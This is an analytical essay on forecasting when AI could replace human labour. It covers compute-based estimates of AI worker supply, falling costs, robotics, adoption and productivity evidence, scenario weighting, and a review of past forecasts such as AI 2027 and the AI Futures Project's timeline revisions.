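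The strongest models are expensive to run. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, on average, on a set of standard tests. That is about $35 an hour, roughly what a skilled employee earns, though the employee might take a day to do the same task. Customers can pay double to run the model 2.5 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks.

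However, the price of a given AI ability is falling very fast. *The Epoch Brief* summarises a study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that it fell by about 47% per quarter over the past three years, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $150 attempt would cost about $12 a year later. The hour of checking would bring the total to $52, so trying the AI first would save $43 per project, or 7% of the freelancer's fee. But people would still do 84% of the projects, and checking would cost more than three times as much as the AI.

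Raising the chance of success to 90% increases the saving to $488. Cheaper computing can therefore make AI worth trying almost everywhere without replacing many people. Large-scale replacement needs better reliability, which also reduces the need for checking.

### How many AI workers the chips could support

A forecaster can estimate the supply of AI labour from the stock of chips:

full-time equivalents = chips × (useful compute per chip-hour / compute per AI worker-hour) × (168 / 40)

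The last factor is there because an AI can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40.

If developers use half of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 for inference, about 10 million are available to run AI models. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips that run models are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. If they achieve a tenth of that speed, each performs 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per hour. Running a model takes about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. An AI worker that produces 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour.

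| Active parameters | FLOP per worker-hour | Workers per chip | Workers at once | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 1.4 × 10^16 | 25 | 250 million | About 1 billion |
| 200 billion | 7.2 × 10^16 | 5 | 50 million | 210 million |
| 1 trillion | 3.6 × 10^17 | 1 | 10 million | 42 million |

A model that is five times as large, or that uses five times as many tokens per hour of work, supports a fifth as many workers. The table also leaves out the compute for reading documents and instructions, which can be considerable in long tasks.

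Epoch AI's estimate starts from memory because memory limits chip production. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips it could equip, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. *The Epoch Brief* puts the result at 30 to 170 million agents at once for leading models, equivalent to about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million agents. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The agent estimates assume that every chip runs agents and none trains new models, and construction delays could leave some chips idle.

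An earlier calculation, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimated only 6.8 million AI workers. But it argues that they could match the output of 68 to 680 million people in code and documents, because AI writes much faster. The advantage disappears when the work involves clicking through ordinary software, where agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. Agents are getting faster at such work. In a simulation described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model took about 40 minutes per computer task, compared with about 75 for an earlier model. Counting hours can therefore understate or overstate how much work AI would do.

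When a single developer finishes training a model, the developer can run it on the same chips. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token and running takes two, so chips that trained a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds can generate about 3*D*/*T* tokens per second, whatever the model's size. After 100 days of training on 15 trillion tokens, the chips could generate 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for about 100,000 workers at the speed used above. The actual number would be lower because chips are less efficient at running models than at training them. *Counting AGIs* quotes a comparable estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second. One training cluster could therefore staff a very large company, but replacing a national workforce would take a large share of the world's chips.

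Whether that causes a delay depends on how much computing the first AI that can do the work needs. If it has a trillion active parameters and needs ten times as many tokens as the table assumes, the chips would support only 4.2 million full-time equivalents. Reaching 100 million would take about two years if inference capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did in the past year, but more than nine years if it grew 1.4-fold a year. More efficient models would shorten both waits. If the first AI that can do the work is the size of today's leading models, there would be hardly any wait.

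Li and Bye worry more about demand than supply. If a fifth of the compute earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but at its recent growth rate their revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the larger sums refer to Claude Fable 5, they imply a price of about $50 per hour of running an agent, which is more than most American employees earn. Prices would probably have to fall before employers bought that much. Sevilla (2026) found the opposite problem in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, with demand for tokens apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Both can be right at different times, because a shortage encourages companies to order the chips that later cause a glut.

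### Robots and driverless cars

Replacing physical labour requires machines, and factories have to build each one. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, a little over twice as many as ten years earlier. If annual output grew by 10% a year, manufacturers would need about 30 years to build 100 million robots, compared with ten years at 50% growth and between six and seven if output doubled every year. Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, so production of robots that can move around a kitchen or a building site starts from a much smaller base.

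More computing helps train the software that controls a robot, but it doesn't produce motors, gears or batteries. Faster AI progress could still speed up robot production if it gave investors a reason to build factories, or if AI designed robots that were easier to make. A robot that worked 120 hours a week would replace three full-time employees, so fewer robots than jobs would be needed.

Driverless taxis provide the best record so far of AI doing a physical job for paying customers. Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If a taxi driver gives 75 rides a week, those rides would take about 7,000 drivers.

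The number is this small even though Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Besides driving safely on ordinary trips, the company has had to build its fleet, enter cities one by one and deal with rare situations. In November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. One type of mistake can therefore keep a whole fleet off some roads, rather than just one driver.

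### Adoption so far

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Use at work is more limited. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

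If AI were replacing much labour, the same output would take fewer hours of human work. Replacing 5% of all hours would raise output per hour by 5.3% on top of the usual improvement. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1% over the year, which is about the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that the share of companies seeing any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

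The productivity figures suggest that AI had replaced very little labour by late 2026, and they are better evidence than labour's share of income. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times (2026), and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed, for example by raising the profits of companies that sell chips. But the share has been falling for decades, and if AI had replaced many workers, productivity should have jumped as well.

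### How long the lag could last

Economists who expect slow adoption often compare AI with electricity. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't see the largest gains from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the layout of the old factories, which owners had built around a central steam engine. The gains came after they rebuilt, with a separate motor for each machine. By this analogy, companies in 2026 have bought AI but haven't yet reorganised around it. They would have to change who does what, how they check work and who is liable for errors, and more computing wouldn't speed that up much.

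The opposing view is that the comparison applies only to AI that helps with part of a job. An AI that could do a whole office job could take instructions by email and hand in finished work as a remote employee does, so employers wouldn't have to redesign anything. Hong and colleagues give this as a possible reason why AI's economic effect has lagged behind its test scores. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. People will hand over each task once AI meets all its requirements, as Epoch AI did with its charts.

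Both readings imply little replacement while AI fails five out of six freelance projects, so the figures for 2026 don't show which is right. The faster reading exaggerates how sudden the change would be. Suppose three bookkeepers each spend two thirds of the day on tasks that AI can do. Their employer can give the remaining tasks to one of them and dismiss the other two, even though AI can't do the whole of anyone's job. Replacement can therefore begin well before AI can do whole jobs, and the first sign would be fewer people doing the same work.

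The lag will probably vary widely between kinds of work. A client who buys a finished animation can switch to AI with the next order, so a lag of a year or two is plausible once AI is good enough and cheaper. Hospitals, courts and government offices have to change rules and settle who is responsible for mistakes, which could take a decade. Plumbing and care work also can't be automated until robots can do them. An early sign of the short lag would be a fall in spending on human freelancers soon after AI passes most projects in the Remote Labor Index. If that spending hardly changed for several years afterwards, the comparison with electricity would look much stronger.

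## Combining the evidence and checking it against past forecasts

A forecaster can combine the separate estimates by listing a few scenarios for compute growth that cover everything that could happen without overlapping. Each scenario gets a weight, which is its probability, and a conditional probability, which is the chance of labour-replacing AI by some year if that scenario comes true. Then

chance of arrival = sum of (weight × conditional probability) over all scenarios

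Suppose, using invented numbers, that compute has a 40% chance of growing at its recent rate until 2030, a 40% chance of growing more slowly and a 20% chance of nearly ceasing to grow. Suppose also that the chances of AI being able to replace most human labour by the end of 2030 in these scenarios are 50%, 30% and 15%. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 15%, or 35%.

A forecaster more pessimistic about compute might use weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, which give 28%. This doubles the chance of a near-halt but lowers the forecast by only seven percentage points, because it moves a fifth of the weight between two scenarios whose conditional probabilities differ by 35 points. A forecaster certain of a near-halt would still say 15%, since developers would keep their chips, methods would go on improving and the requirement might be close.

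The change would be larger if the conditional probabilities were further apart. A forecaster who thinks that methods hardly improve without new chips, and that the requirement is a few years of growth away, might choose 70%, 20% and 2%. The same change of weights then lowers the forecast from 36% to 23%. It also matters more for later years, because a slowdown has had longer to take effect. Repeating the sum for several years produces a full distribution, again with invented numbers:

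| Arrival by the end of | Full growth | Slower growth | Near-halt | Total with weights 40, 40, 20 | Total with weights 20, 40, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 18% | 10% | 19% | 16% |
| 2030 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 35% | 28% |
| 2035 | 80% | 55% | 25% | 59% | 48% |
| 2040 | 90% | 70% | 35% | 71% | 60% |

Linear interpolation between the rows gives a median of early 2034 with the first set of weights and late 2036 with the second.

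The differences between scenarios don't measure the effect of limiting compute. Investors might stop paying for chips because AI had disappointed them, in which case the near-halt would be partly a result of AI being far off. A government that wants to know how much a legal cap would delay AI needs a separate estimate for that case. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around such conditional questions, because a decision-maker given only a probability of 20% learns little about whether any action would change it.

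### Eighteen months of forecasts

The 35% can't be checked yet, but some older, related forecasts can. In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts of the previous 18 months by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had written a widely read article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics had accused him of believing company hype.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
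|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
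| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most other forecasters. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Todd finds that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

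The worst forecasting errors were about mathematics. The researchers' median date for AI solving a Millennium-class problem was about 28 years too late, and Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panel members gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040.

The time horizon nearly reached the panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% reliability was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May.

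Many of these misses probably have the same cause, which makes them less damning than the same number of unrelated errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

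People who already expected fast progress did better at forecasting test scores. Half of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey of AI forecasters expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. The participants' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on a test of software repairs (88% against 80.9%) and too low on one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They also expected the leading AI companies to have $16 billion in yearly revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Skill at predicting next year's test scores therefore gives little reason to prefer one person's date for labour-replacing AI over another's.

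Simple rules are hard to beat over short periods. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament three years later and found that individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about rare events and slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Still, a forecaster who departs from the recent trend in AI should have a specific reason, such as a limit on chip production, rather than just a feeling that the trend is too steep.

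### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop, with figures for revenue, test scores and computing, whereas most forecasts give one number for one date. In their scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. When they published it in April 2025, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

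In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of real events with the scenario. A score of 100% means that a quantity moved as fast as they had predicted, and 50% means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. Some of the results behind it were:

- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
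- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% time horizon moved at 104% of the pace of their model's central run, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58–66%. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. New data account for some of the rise, but the project had also dropped older predictions and changed how it graded AI's contribution to research, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Revenue had moved well ahead of the scenario by then. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about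 $65 billion a year, while the scenario's largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026. The least accurate predictions were of a Chinese national AI effort, which hadn't visibly begun, and of growing public concern about AI, which one survey showed barely rising.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. They made this adjustment with the AI Futures Model. Because the model also accounts for AI speeding up research, the delay of roughly six to twelve months isn't due to slower inputs alone.

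A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centres, while AI's speed-up of research, which drives the scenario, scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the score was low because the group now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed, though it thinks the help has since grown about as fast as predicted. This is a fair answer about the rate of growth, but it still leaves AI's help at the end of 2025 no greater than the scenario had assumed at its start. Nobody can observe this help directly.

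A commenter there raised a harder problem. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will improve steadily until early 2027 and then take over most office work within months. Accurate predictions about the steady period are weak evidence for the sudden change, since people who expect slower change predicted much the same for 2025 and 2026. Lifland thinks careful observers will be able to tell which view is right before AGI arrives, but worries that people won't change their minds because the evidence may be subtle.

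### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved a good deal after publication. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records the medians up to January 2026, and later updates continue the series. The project uses "AGI" here to mean TED-AI.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
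|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Newspapers exaggerated how much later the forecasts had become. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median of a new one, and some mistook Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI became two to three years later.

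Much of that move came from corrections to the forecasting model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) listed many problems with the original version. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after correcting the model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, then to 2035 after early results from the replacement model. Kokotajlo also thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Other forecasters moved to later dates too. Wiblin (2026) says expected dates across the AI world became earlier in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then in the second half of the year became later than they had been before that shift.

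The return to earlier dates was based more on measurements. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months, after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. They also gave some weight to Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

In August they added two new methods. One extrapolates revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

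months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2 and a required uplift of 20, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. It would have to double about 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. That date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it considered biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from 1.2 would add almost a year.

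### Responsive or fragile?

Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but the direction of the change shouldn't be predictable beforehand, because someone who expects to forecast an earlier date next year should adopt that date now. A forecast that moves later and then earlier meets this standard better than one that moves steadily in one direction.

In April 2026, while discussing the team's update with readers, Kokotajlo also said in advance that the forecast would change with a clear acceleration in the time horizon, better studies of uplift, or AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. The August update used the last two kinds of evidence. By contrast, lowering the time horizon required for an Automated Coder because Opus 4.6 was impressive looks more like a spur-of-the-moment reaction.

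The widths of the forecast ranges are more worrying than the shifts in their medians. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder in August were June 2027 and October 2070, so a two-year shift in the median is small by comparison. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years since January. A forecaster whose median moves that much in eight months should probably admit more uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again in November after an acceleration that was very unlikely under their model, which also suggests that more uncertainty is warranted.

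In 2025, Lifland allowed for such errors. The original model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because the model might have left something out. Lifland now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. Forecasters using the scenario method can make a similar allowance by moving each conditional probability away from a favoured model's estimate and widening the range of dates in both directions.

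### Mistakes that recur

A forecast date for AGI can move later without the forecaster having made a mistake, though a forecast that always puts AGI ten years away is flawed. In the invented example above, the median is early 2034. If 2030 ends without labour-replacing AI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the median should move to mid-2039, because the early dates have been ruled out and the long tail remains. A forecaster can calculate this expected drift in advance and publish it. Drift beyond that amount means the original distribution put too much weight on early years. Legg made this easy to check by publishing a whole distribution.

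Company leaders have a stake in their forecasts because they raise money on the promise of powerful AI. One reader's reply to *The case for AGI by 2030* compares them with cryptocurrency executives forecasting cryptocurrency's future, and concludes that their dates are weak evidence. Their record is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly early could still be right.

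AI company leaders also see unreleased models, which makes their forecasts informative, so correcting for their past bias is better than ignoring them. However, a correction learned from six-month predictions may not suit a date several years away. Anthropic officially forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance, but credited the company for making a prediction at all.

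Critics of the companies have stakes too. The AI Futures Project campaigns for slower AI development, and early dates make its case more urgent. But knowing that a source is biased doesn't tell us how large the bias is. Lifland once tried to correct for this kind of bias, assuming that people drawn to AI safety were likely to expect AI too soon. This gave a median of 2060 in 2021, but Lifland cut it to 2050 a year later after underestimating progress on two tests.

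Most forecasts that have come due are about benchmark scores rather than work, because scores are easy to check. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The main evidence against this is AI revenue, which has beaten nearly everyone's forecasts, but customers can pay a great deal for AI that helps their staff without replacing any of them. A fairer test of labour forecasts would use predictions of measures such as the share of freelance projects for which clients accept AI's work.

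**Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence when they share a model.** Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder "independently". But all three only set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the same model, with the same assumptions about growth in compute and algorithms, then turns that requirement into a date. The same people also chose the inputs, and the project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, though they add that all of them have significant limitations. Survey respondents and traders read the compute models, however, so the methods are not fully independent.

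Averaging forecasts helps much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose three forecasts each have a typical error of four years. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 2.3 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 3.7 years, so the two extra forecasts add almost nothing. Independently checking a compute-based date therefore requires a method that could give a different date, such as projecting how many paid projects AI completes or how few hours of human work companies need for the same output.
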